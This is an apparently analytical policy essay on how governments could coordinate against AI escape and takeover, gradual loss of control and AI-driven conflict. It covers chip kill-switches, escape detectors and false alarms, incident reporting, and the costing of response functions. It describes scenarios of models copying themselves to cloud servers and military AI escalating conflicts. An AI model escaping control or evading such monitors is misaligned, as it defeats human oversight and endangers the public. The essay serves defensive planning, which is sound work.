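Even a list of emergency contacts would save time. Without one, an American developer that traced a copy to a Chinese data centre would probably call a US agency, which would contact a Chinese agency, which would then have to find the data centre's operator. If each step took half an hour, the warning would take 90 minutes to reach the operator. If the developer had the operator's number and both governments' permission to call it, it could reach the operator in a few minutes.

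## Where do the capabilities suited to different scenarios conflict?

Several capabilities that help in one scenario make another more dangerous. For example, an American company that could phone a Chinese data centre and have a computer switched off within minutes would be well placed to stop an escaped AI. During a confrontation over Taiwan, an American officer might try to use the same phone line to switch off computers that China needed. Good design can ease some of these conflicts, but others would remain even if every system worked perfectly, because governments have limited money, staff and attention.

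### Off-switches that a rival could use

In a fast takeover, governments would want to stop AI chips quickly, including chips abroad. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, a paper from 2025, argues for giving authorities an emergency shutdown capacity. One way to do this would be to make chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new digitally signed licence. Whoever held the signing keys could halt a chip by withholding its licence.

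Between rivals, such a switch would be a weapon. A state that could disable its enemy's AI at the start of a war would have a strong reason to do so, and the enemy would have a reason to strike first. China already worries about this. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, over fears that someone could track its H20 chips and turn them off remotely (Tang 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). Nvidia denied that its chips allowed this. The regulator also cited calls in the US Congress for tracking exported chips. By November 2026 Congress was negotiating one such proposal, the Chip Security Act, as part of the annual defence bill (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). Beijing may still be worried by the act, even though it aims to detect smuggling rather than to switch chips off.

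NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls built-in off-switches a gift to hackers and hostile actors. The company has a commercial reason to oppose them, but the danger is real. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) lists ways to attack a licence system, including destroying all the signing keys, which would permanently disable the chips. Gruetzemacher wants circuit-breakers to disconnect the system by default if someone tampers with them. That makes sense against an AI trying to keep itself running, but it also lets a rival cause a shutdown just by damaging the mechanism.

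Licence length involves a similar trade-off. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* suggests making licences valid for days, so that chips keep working if the network fails. With seven-day licences, a chip would run for an average of three and a half days after a government stopped renewing its licence, which could be far too long in a takeover. One-hour licences would shorten this delay, but a broken cable could then stop a country's AI within an hour, and its government might blame a rival.

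Governments would also have to decide who could order a halt. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes two opposite arrangements. In one, each bloc can disable much of the other's AI computing, which gives a country that is falling behind some leverage over the leader. In the other, a chip keeps running as long as any one of several major states signs its licence, so it stops only if all of them refuse to sign. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) mentions majority approval as another option.

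As an illustration, suppose five governments hold keys. In a real emergency, each has an 80% chance of agreeing to a halt within an hour. In any year, each has a 2% chance of misusing its key or losing it to someone who does. If they act independently:

| Governments needed to disable chips | Chance of a halt within an hour in an emergency | Chance of a wrongful shutdown each year |
|---|---:|---:|
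| **Any one** | 99.97% | 9.6% |
| **Any three** | 94% | 0.008% |
| **All five** | 33% | Almost zero |

Because governments don't act independently, requiring three of the five to sign is a worse compromise than it looks. If three were allies, they could disable the other two countries' chips whenever they liked. With only two rival blocs, a majority vote isn't possible, so either one bloc can act alone or both have to agree.

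A safer arrangement would let each government halt chips on its own territory immediately but require joint consent to halt chips abroad. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that other countries could check from outside that a data centre had shut down, by measuring its power use or perhaps by thermal imaging. The arrangement would work well when both governments wanted to stop the same system, but it wouldn't help if one of them refused.

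Some emergency measures would look like an attack under any international arrangement. Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* discusses high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, which a government would have to produce by exploding a nuclear weapon far above the Earth. Its rivals would have minutes to decide whether a war had begun.

### Openness that helps an enemy

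To diagnose a problem jointly, countries have to show outsiders what their AI systems do and where they run, and an enemy could use the same information. If a military disclosed that its air-defence AI confused two types of aircraft, researchers could check other systems for the same fault, but enemy pilots could exploit it.

States have reason to fear that inspectors will spy on them. In January 1999 American officials acknowledged that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects that states may refuse to let inspectors into military data centres or classified research programmes. Their rivals would still need to know what was inside, but from outside they could not easily tell a government protecting ordinary military secrets from one hiding a banned project.

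Securing data centres can conflict with using the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such deterrence is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and can damage them. A list of a country's data centres would therefore reassure a rival partly by showing it what to attack. If the country strengthened those data centres against thieves and escaping models, the risk of an AI takeover would fall, but the rival might fear losing its ability to stop the country's projects.

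One remedy is to reveal less. Aarne and Petrie want AI chips to carry a security processor that could prove specific claims about a chip's use, such as that it took no part in a training run above an agreed limit. The owner would know what the processor was proving and could refuse. If two blocs distrusted each other's hardware, each could supply one of two processors, and the chip would lock if their outputs didn't match. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of finished devices. Testing one in 1,000 would give them a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 tampered devices, and testing three in 1,000 would raise that to 95%.

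Barnett suggests that if nobody trusted these methods, states could switch off their chips and let rival inspectors confirm that they were off. The inspectors would learn very little, but the chips would do no useful work.

These methods are better suited to checking compliance than to diagnosis. A chip may show whether a training run broke a limit, but to find out why a system is attacking hospitals, investigators need its logs and instructions, and probably the model itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a way to run a model only on approved devices that prevent anyone from extracting it. Foreign investigators could use this to query a model without being able to copy it, although they would still learn a lot about its capabilities.

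### Blame and early warning

Attribution matters most in a conflict between states, and early warning matters most in a fast takeover. Attribution can discourage warnings, which usually have to come from the system's operator. The operator may be at fault, and anything it admits could help others sue or accuse it.

No-blame reporting can ease this for companies, but states have an additional legal problem. A navy that warns of a malfunctioning drone admits that the drone belongs to its own government, which is therefore responsible for it. A government that receives a warning about a model in one of its data centres can no longer plead ignorance if it fails to act. Officials on both sides might therefore prefer to keep the message out of official channels.

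A compromise could follow American law on air accidents. In lawsuits for damages, courts cannot admit the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about the probable cause of a crash, but they can use its investigators' factual reports. An AI agreement could keep the warning and the responders' conclusions out of legal claims, while preserving the logs for anyone who later had to establish responsibility. Intelligence agencies and newspapers would still draw their own conclusions from a warning.

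States could also agree to pay for damage without deciding whether anyone was negligent. In January 1978 a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Under a 1972 convention, the state that launches a satellite is liable for damage on the ground even if it wasn't at fault. The Soviet Union paid C$3 million in 1981, about half of what Canada had claimed. A similar rule for military AI would let a government admit a malfunction without admitting negligence.

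A state that attacked deliberately could gain the protection by calling the attack a malfunction and paying. The protection would have to lapse if investigators later found that someone had ordered the attack, so a separate inquiry into responsibility would still be necessary.

### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

To respond quickly to a takeover or a cyberattack, a government might let officials cut off networks without consulting the cabinet, and let AI defences act without consulting officials. Each step moves decisions further from the public, which is the harm in the gradual loss of control scenario.

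There is still a strong case for letting AI systems act without human approval of each action. Suppose an AI system defending a power grid proposes 600 actions an hour and one officer has to approve them. With six seconds for each, the officer will either approve nearly everything without thinking or let the defence fall behind. War would increase the pressure. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesises that even wars that aren't between great powers make states more likely to deploy AI they can't properly control, or to give it dangerous powers. The paper treats this as speculative because there is little direct evidence.

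AI-run defences can also make a conflict worse. Stix and colleagues include a scenario in *The Loss of Control Playbook* in which a military AI misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches jamming drones, and both sides then mobilise AI-directed systems. They put the cost at $5.5 trillion (range $1–10 trillion), based on estimates of the economic damage from a US–China conflict over Taiwan.

The changes may last after the danger has passed. An office that automated its work in a crisis might find that the system was cheaper than people and that its former staff had found other jobs. Legal powers can persist too. President Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since. American law ends such an emergency after a year unless it is renewed, but this does little to restrain the president, who holds the powers and also decides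 whether to renew them. France gave its parliament a larger role after the Paris attacks of November 2015, but parliament extended the state of emergency six times over nearly two years and then wrote some of the powers into ordinary law.

Governments could still limit the damage. They could authorise AI defences in advance to take reversible steps that affect only their own networks, such as isolating a server. A person would have to approve any step that was permanent or had effects abroad. Emergency powers could lapse unless the legislature voted to extend them, preferably by a larger majority each time. Before an office made emergency automation permanent, it would have to show that its staff could still do the work.

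International controls on chips would need limits as well, because the governments in charge could use them to pursue their own interests, as Aarne and Petrie acknowledge. Aarne and Petrie would keep enforcement off people's personal devices, and possibly design AI chips so that small clusters could always run without permission. Keeping the public in control has drawbacks, since malicious users would benefit from that exemption too, and requiring a person's approval will sometimes give an attacker extra minutes.

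### Alarms that go off too often

A detector for a fast takeover should be very sensitive, because missing one real escape could be disastrous. Suppose a company runs 10,000 AI jobs a day and its detector wrongly flags one harmless job in 1,000. The detector will produce ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If there is also one real escape a year, each alarm has about a 0.03% chance of being real, and staff who know this will stop responding quickly.

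Mengesha warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax standards. Tornado warnings give some idea of how much harm this could do. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed more people in areas with more false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in the false-alarm rate raised expected deaths by 12–29%. AI emergencies may be different, since trained staff rather than the general public would receive most of the alarms.

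Between nuclear powers, the greater danger is that people will believe a false alarm. On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya, Norway, to study the northern lights. On Russian radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine. A single missile could plausibly have been the start of an attack, because a high-altitude nuclear explosion could have blinded Russia's radar before the main strike. Russian nuclear forces went on high alert for about eight minutes, and aides brought President Boris Yeltsin the briefcase he would have used to authorise a launch. Norway had told Russia about the rocket weeks earlier, but the message hadn't reached the radar crews.

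In November 1979, data from a training exercise made US warning computers show a large Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced false warnings twice. In each case, officers checked with the satellites and radar stations directly and found no missiles. The Soviet alarm that Stanislav Petrov dismissed in 1983 came from sunlight reflecting off high clouds. According to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*, a different officer or an AI-run control centre would probably have judged the alarm differently.

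Independent evidence stopped several of these alarms from going further, and AI companies could add similar checks. Suppose that each check correctly dismisses 99% of false alarms but also wrongly dismisses 10% of real ones:

| Stage | False alarms a year | Chance of catching the real escape | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Detector alone** | 3,650 | 100% | 0.03% |
| **After one check** | 36.5 | 90% | 2.4% |
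| **After two checks** | 0.4 | 81% | 69% |

The company could pause a single job as soon as the detector flagged it, since a pause disrupts little. It could send other countries a provisional warning after one check, and ask them to shut anything down only after two. This would spare foreign officials thousands of false alarms, but the second check would dismiss some real escapes, so the company should keep the paused job isolated even after a check rejects the alarm. The figures also assume that the checks are independent, but two copies of the same model might make the same mistake, just as two officers looking at the same satellite data would have seen the same five missiles in 1983.

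### Would separate bodies avoid these conflicts?

Governments could perhaps avoid most of these conflicts by giving each function to a different body. For example, a confidential reporting centre would have no role in prosecutions, and the statisticians who measure people's dependence on AI would have no emergency powers.

Giving these functions to separate bodies is probably the best remedy for the conflict between assigning blame and getting early warning, as NASA's reporting system for pilots suggests. It could also make openness safer if a technical team examined the evidence and gave intelligence agencies only its conclusions.

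It would do much less about off-switches and emergency powers, because a specialised shutdown agency could still disable other people's computers, whatever its official purpose.

Separation can also create gaps. In 1995 one part of the Russian government had Norway's notice of a rocket launch while another was preparing for a possible nuclear attack. Mengesha warns that organisations planning in isolation may duplicate work, adopt incompatible procedures or leave important jobs unassigned. If a confidential reporting centre learned that a model had escaped but wasn't allowed to name the company, responders would lose time finding out whom to call. The centre would need permission to give responders the name in an emergency, and responders would have to keep it from prosecutors.

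### Money, staff and attention

Separate bodies also need more people. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or at least five full-time people once holidays and illness are included. Three bodies with four desks each would need about 60 people, compared with about 20 for a single shared centre with four desks. AI analysts would be especially hard to recruit because most work for companies.

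Sudden dangers usually attract money more easily than gradual ones. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States moved its disaster agency, FEMA, into a new Department of Homeland Security that focused on terrorism. Before Hurricane Katrina struck in 2005, emergency managers warned that FEMA's readiness was eroding. A serious AI-run cyberattack could similarly shift budgets towards shutdown teams and military defences and away from measuring gradual loss of control.

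Uncertainty also makes it harder to coordinate against gradual loss of control, because nobody knows how much dependence on AI would be too much to reverse. Mengesha describes experiments in which people had to contribute money to avoid crossing a catastrophic climate threshold. When they didn't know where the threshold was, their contributions collapsed, even though they wanted to cooperate.

The monitoring also needs steady funding. Mengesha expects that without it, live indicators will deteriorate into occasional check-ins that give no early warning. Safeguards built into chips or treaties can't prevent that decline. Every year, a finance minister can postpone testing whether a tax office can work without AI and see no harm from the delay, but can't postpone the response to a cyberattack.

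## Which functions serve all three scenarios and are worth building first?

Governments with limited budgets have to choose which coordination functions to fund before they know which scenario will occur, if any. A *robust investment* is spending that is worth making across all the scenarios considered, for a wide range of probabilities. Few coordination functions obviously qualify. Off-switches do little about gradual loss of control and can make a conflict worse, while annual statistics arrive too late to help with a fast takeover.

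### Choosing without agreed probabilities

The usual way to compare investments is to give each possible future a probability, weight each plan's benefits by those probabilities and choose the plan with the highest average. This works badly when experts can't agree on the probabilities, as they can't for AI catastrophes. *Robust decision making*, which researchers at RAND developed, starts from the plans instead. As Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) explain in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, it doesn't depend on a best-estimate forecast. In outline, analysts do four things:

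1. They list the plans they could adopt.
2. They simulate each plan in hundreds or thousands of possible futures.
3. They look for the conditions in which each plan fails.
4. They revise the plans to deal with those failures, and test them again.

The aim is a plan that does tolerably well in nearly every future, along with a list of the conditions in which it wouldn't.

*Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with the board game Othello. A player who prepares only for the opponent's most likely moves has to improvise after the first surprise. Testing a general rule, such as keeping many moves available, on billions of simulated games shows that the rule starts to fail in the endgame, so the player can prepare a different approach for that stage. The proposal reports no known use of this kind of modelling for AI governance.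 Working through three futures by hand is much cruder, but it shows the logic.

One way to score "tolerably well" is by *regret*, the gap between how a decision turned out and the best possible result. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) tests climate policies in 100 different model structures and prefers the one with the smallest maximum regret. A simpler rule compares only each plan's worst outcome, but *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes that rule as often too conservative. If one future is terrible under every plan, the simpler rule can end up ranking plans only by how they do in that future, whereas regret counts only losses that a different choice would have avoided.

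### A regret example

Suppose a government can build one of four functions, and scores each from 0 to 10 for how much it would help in each scenario. The scores are illustrative:

| Function | Fast takeover | Gradual loss of control | Multipolar AI conflict | Largest regret |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Shutdown** | 9 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| **Indicators** | 1 | 9 | 2 | 8 |
| **Deconfliction with attribution** | 2 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
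| **Notification with diagnosis** | 6 | 5 | 7 | 4 |

If the government builds the shutdown system and people gradually lose control, its payoff is 1 when it could have been 9, a regret of 8. Notification with diagnosis would never be the best choice if the government knew which scenario was coming, but its largest regret is only 4.

The best choice can still depend on how likely each scenario is. If a fast takeover has probability *p* and the other two scenarios are equally likely, shutdown scores an average of 2 + 7*p*. Notification with diagnosis averages 6 whatever the probabilities, so shutdown is better once *p* exceeds about 57%. The same calculation gives about 56% for indicators and 67% for deconfliction. A specialised function is therefore the better choice only if a government is fairly confident about which scenario is coming.

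This all depends on the assumed scores, which nobody has measured. The 5 for gradual loss of control may be too high, because a warning system designed for emergencies has little to report when nothing sudden happens. If the true score is 2, the largest regret for notification with diagnosis rises to 7, and shutdown overtakes that option at about 45%.

The government could also divide its money equally among the three specialised functions. If a third of the money buys a third of each function's benefit, and the benefits add up, the largest regret is about 5.3, which is worse than the 4 from funding the shared function. But the first part of the money often does the most good. If a third of the money buys half of each function's benefit, the largest regret falls to 3.5, and dividing the money becomes the better choice. The example therefore supports funding the shared function first more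 strongly than it supports funding only that function.

In *Tough enough?* (2020), Mogensen and Thorstad examine a related rule called *robust satisficing*, under which planners look for an option that is good enough in as many futures as possible. If a score of 5 is good enough, notification with diagnosis passes in all three scenarios and each other option passes in one. If the threshold is 8, notification with diagnosis passes in none and each other option still passes in one. Mogensen and Thorstad ask why anyone should settle for good enough, and whether the rule is plausible only because people secretly rely on probabilities they say they don't have.

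The second worry applies to regret too. Suppose someone adds a fourth scenario in which shutdown scores 9 and everything else scores 0. The largest regret for notification with diagnosis rises to 9, and the rule now selects shutdown, however improbable the new scenario is. Planners therefore have to judge which scenarios are probable enough to include in the table.

### Real overlap and overlap in name

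A function that appears useful in all three scenarios may be three different jobs with the same name. For example, a government that paid for the monitoring needed in one scenario would not get the monitoring needed in the other two. In a fast takeover, monitoring means checking a model's internal activity every second. In a gradual loss of control, it means surveying payrolls and public offices every year. Between rival states, it means watching each other's forces and data centres.

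In practice, a function serves more than one scenario if the same people would use the same data and procedures in each. A duty officer who can authenticate a message, recognise a warning about a runaway model and find the right engineer at any hour would do nearly the same work if a military drone malfunctioned. But that officer would have little role in studying whether tax officials were losing their skills. Notification is therefore useful for both takeover and conflict, but much less so for gradual loss of control.

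Record-keeping carries over between the scenarios more than most functions do. Engineers can use logs to learn how a model escaped, and investigators can use the same logs to help find out whether a person gave it orders. Rules that let outsiders see company data would also help statisticians, who would mostly need totals rather than logs of one incident.

The best candidate for a function that serves all three scenarios without changes is an exercise in which an important service runs without AI. A hospital that did this for a day would learn whether patients could get treatment during an emergency shutdown, whether staff were losing the ability to work unaided, and how much damage an enemy could do by attacking its AI supplier. It would use the same people, data and procedure for all three purposes.

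### Six things governments could start with

The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) with Chinese and foreign contributors. The study suggests some of the groundwork, including cross-border contact points, joint exercises and common fields for incident reports, but doesn't estimate their cost. The rough estimates below cover one country with one large AI developer and assume that a specialist costs $200,000 for 200 working days.

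| Candidate | First-year cost | Lead time | Fast takeover | Gradual loss of control | Multipolar AI conflict |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---|
| **24-hour contact point** | $1.0m | 1–3 months | High | Low | High |
| **Common incident terms** | $0.6m | 3–12 months | High | Medium | Medium |
| **Record preservation** | $4.4m | 3–12 months | High | Medium | High |
| **Technical roster** | $0.3m | 6–12 months | High | Low | High if rivals accept it |
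| **Two joint exercises** | $0.9m | 3–6 months | High | High if services run without AI | Medium |
| **Response registry** | $2.0m | 6–12 months | High | Medium | Low between rivals |

The total is about $9 million. Even if the true cost were five times higher, it would be small compared with the cost of pausing a leading model for a month.

A *24-hour contact point* needs at least five staff. Many governments already have one for nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks or cyberattacks, and could add AI to its duties for much less than $1 million. The contact point would need a current list of engineers and officials who could act on a warning.

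*Common incident terms* would need even fewer resources, if governments could agree on them. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident as an event that leads to consequences such as injury, disruption or loss. That definition would exclude a model that escaped but hadn't yet harmed anyone, although the study recommends that countries share near misses too. If one government used this definition and another counted the escape itself as an incident, they could misread each other's warnings and statistics.

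*Record preservation* is the most expensive item, but still affordable. If a developer's internal agents produce 10 trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, they generate 40 terabytes of text a day, or 14,600 terabytes a year. At $25 per terabyte a month, storing a full year's text costs about $4.4 million annually. A 90-day limit would cut the bill by three-quarters, but it could erase evidence before anyone looked for it. Anthropic, for example, did not find its January 2026 incident until August.

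Customers may object to companies keeping their conversations for a year. Governments could start with records of the companies' internal research and tests, which usually involve far less customer data. The Medicare break-in and the false police tip in Philadelphia both happened during such work.

The *technical roster* would be a list of perhaps 30 specialists from several countries who train together for ten days a year and agree to be available in an emergency. Background checks and persuading each government to accept the others' experts would take the most time. Economists and statisticians on a separate list could handle gradual loss of control.

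*Joint exercises* could follow the model of Polaris II, a simulated disease emergency that the World Health Organization ran in April 2026. Several countries used it to test how information moved, how quickly they could mobilise staff and how well they coordinated. An AI version could begin with a vague warning from abroad and end with a hospital working without its AI systems.

Contact points, common terms and record preservation should come first, because the other candidates depend on them. Specialists can't diagnose an incident if the logs have been deleted, and two governments that don't know whom to call will mostly learn from a joint exercise that they need contact points.

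The table also shows that this spending would help least with gradual loss of control. Governments should set aside some money for shared indicators from the start, because an emergency fund will rarely pay for them.

### The registry of response plans

The sixth candidate is the *Scenario Response Registry* that Mengesha proposed in March 2026. It would work in four steps:

1. An independent panel with rotating members writes a library of scenarios, each with a description of the possible harm.
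2. AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file "if-then" plans. Each plan sets out what would trigger action, what the organisation would then do and what resources it has committed.
3. A public authority compares the plans, looks for gaps and suggests changes.
4. The panel updates the library after exercises and real incidents.

The plans would have dates and a standard format, so the authority could compare them and see whether organisations had done what they promised. Outsiders might see the scenarios but not the plans.

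Suppose a model has copied itself to a commercial cloud. The developer plans to ask the cloud provider to isolate the copy within ten minutes, but the provider plans to wait for a government order, which the agency plans to issue within 24 hours. Each plan might look sensible to the organisation that wrote it, but together they could leave the copy running for a day. This delay is much easier to fix if the organisations find it by comparing their plans in advance than if they discover it during an escape.

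The registry could also hold plans for slower problems, such as what a tax authority would do if its staff failed a test of working without AI. Rival militaries would be much less likely to file honest plans, because doing so would show an enemy how they would react.

Mengesha thinks a minimum version would need only a set of scenarios, willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular tabletop exercises. One country or a pair of allies could start, with procedures that let others join later. He says it could fail if the scenarios were too narrow, or too broad for anyone to prepare for. Organisations might also file plans they couldn't carry out, or become complacent because they had filed one. Companies might influence the panel to leave out awkward threats, and officials might use it to expand their own powers.

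Exercises are the best way to make sure that plans can be carried out. For example, if a company promises to have an engineer available within ten minutes, the authority can call on a Sunday and time the response.

### How far countries have got

The World Internet Conference compared 24 countries, including the United States and China, using public information up to 31 August 2026. It graded each country from S, the highest, to D on 22 indicators, and counted an S or A as a "relatively stable" arrangement. These are the results for the indicators closest to emergency coordination:

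| Capability | Countries with stable arrangements | Minimum for an A |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring risks** | About two-thirds | A body responsible for monitoring, a published risk report, and either regular reports or warnings |
| **Responding to incidents** | About 40% | A plan that covers AI; arrangements for coordination, review or recovery; and an exercise or real response |
| **Reporting incidents** | About a quarter | An official channel, a legal duty to report and a record of handling an incident |
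| **Warning other countries and exercising with them** | Fewer than 30% | A multinational exercise involving AI since 2024, and either an agreement to share information or a joint notice |

About 16 of the 24 countries monitor AI risks reasonably well, but at most seven (fewer than 30%) have practised for emergencies with another country. Many governments can therefore notice a problem but have not shown that they can work through it with another country. More than half have stable arrangements for taking part in international bodies and standards, so attending meetings is more common than practising for emergencies.

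An A does not prove that a country is ready. A government could earn one for cross-border work by joining a single exercise in 2024 and signing a notice, even if it had nobody to answer calls at night. The grades may also be too low, because the researchers counted a lack of public evidence as a "no". They would have missed secret arrangements like the classified channel through which Britain learned of the encryption weaknesses.

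The comparison leaves out military AI, so it is of little use for judging readiness for a conflict. None of its indicators measures whether public services could still work without AI, although one covers whether a government publishes a register of the AI it uses.

A good national plan can also leave out coordination with other countries. The Chinese emergency guidelines that Zhang and colleagues describe are for providers of generative AI services within China, so a company could follow them perfectly and still not know whom to contact in another country.

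### Should governments specialise instead?

On the scores in the regret example, someone who gives a fast takeover a 70% probability should first build the shutdown system, which would average 6.9, compared with 6 for notification with diagnosis. The case for preparing for the *worst* scenario is harder to answer, because it doesn't require that scenario to be likely. Even if all three are equally probable, shutdown scores higher when each point of help in a takeover is worth more than about 2.7 times a point in the others. Someone who expects a takeover to kill everyone, and the other scenarios to leave survivors, could easily weight the points that way.

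The World Internet Conference also recommends different responses to different dangers, with long-term monitoring where harm builds up slowly and safeguards before release where it could be rapid and irreversible.

This is a good reason to build specialised functions, but it only weakly supports skipping the shared ones. A shutdown system that covers one country needs someone to warn its neighbours, so part of its score of 9 depends on notification. The shared functions also take few enough resources that they needn't displace much else. And people disagree about which scenario is worst, since gradual loss of control, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, can also end with people unable to secure food or land.

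Governments can specialise later if the evidence becomes clearer. The LessWrong proposal recommends *signposts*, observable signs that it is time to change plans. For instance, after repeated failures in tests without AI, governments could move money towards retraining and shared indicators. But according to the proposal, a signpost may appear only when it is already time to act if everyone keeps information secret. That is a reason to start slow work early, such as vetting specialists and negotiating access to records.

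### Should prevention come first?

Preventing an AI system from escaping is better than trying to track it down across the world afterwards. Zhang and colleagues compare the choice to fire safety and say they care more about fire-resistant building codes than about fire escapes. The case for prevention is close to decisive for the fastest takeovers, because a warning may not help once a superhuman system has escaped. Governments could also use emergency plans as an excuse to allow riskier development.

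Mengesha agrees that prevention deserves priority for existential risk, but asks where the next dollar would do the most good. Even a safeguard that works 99% of the time has an even chance of failing at least once in 69 independent tests. An organisation that has spent almost everything on prevention may gain more from its first few exercises than from another small improvement in the safeguard.

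The two aims also overlap. Preserved records help engineers repair the weakness that let a model escape, and writing a response plan can reveal that a company has no way to stop its own system. To limit complacency, regulators could refuse to accept a response plan as a reason to relax safeguards.

### Should governments wait for a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues make the best case for expecting little international coordination until something goes badly wrong. Experts had long understood the dangers of nuclear accidents and bank failures, but governments accepted stronger international rules only after Chernobyl and the 2008 financial crash. A crisis shortens negotiations and makes it harder for one reluctant party to block them. An official might conclude that effort spent before a crisis will be wasted.

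But Wilkinson and colleagues reject waiting passively, because a crisis is more likely to produce lasting rules where institutions already exist. For example, negotiators of the nuclear convention didn't have to start from nothing, because the IAEA had published guidelines on reporting cross-border releases in 1985, a year before Chernobyl. Similarly, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies set up a body to inspect each other's plants, and operators around the world used it as a model for their own association after Chernobyl.

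A fast takeover or gradual loss of control might also never produce a crisis that could be used to build political will. Smaller incidents may create some without a disaster. The American proposal for an incident channel, for example, came only two months after the attack on Hugging Face, although it is unclear how much the attack influenced the proposal.

Some preparation doesn't require a treaty. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that the Financial Stability Board could extend its existing crisis arrangements to financial shocks involving AI, and that the UN's digital technology office could write procedures for cross-border incidents. Officials at both could start within their current mandates and practise with willing countries.
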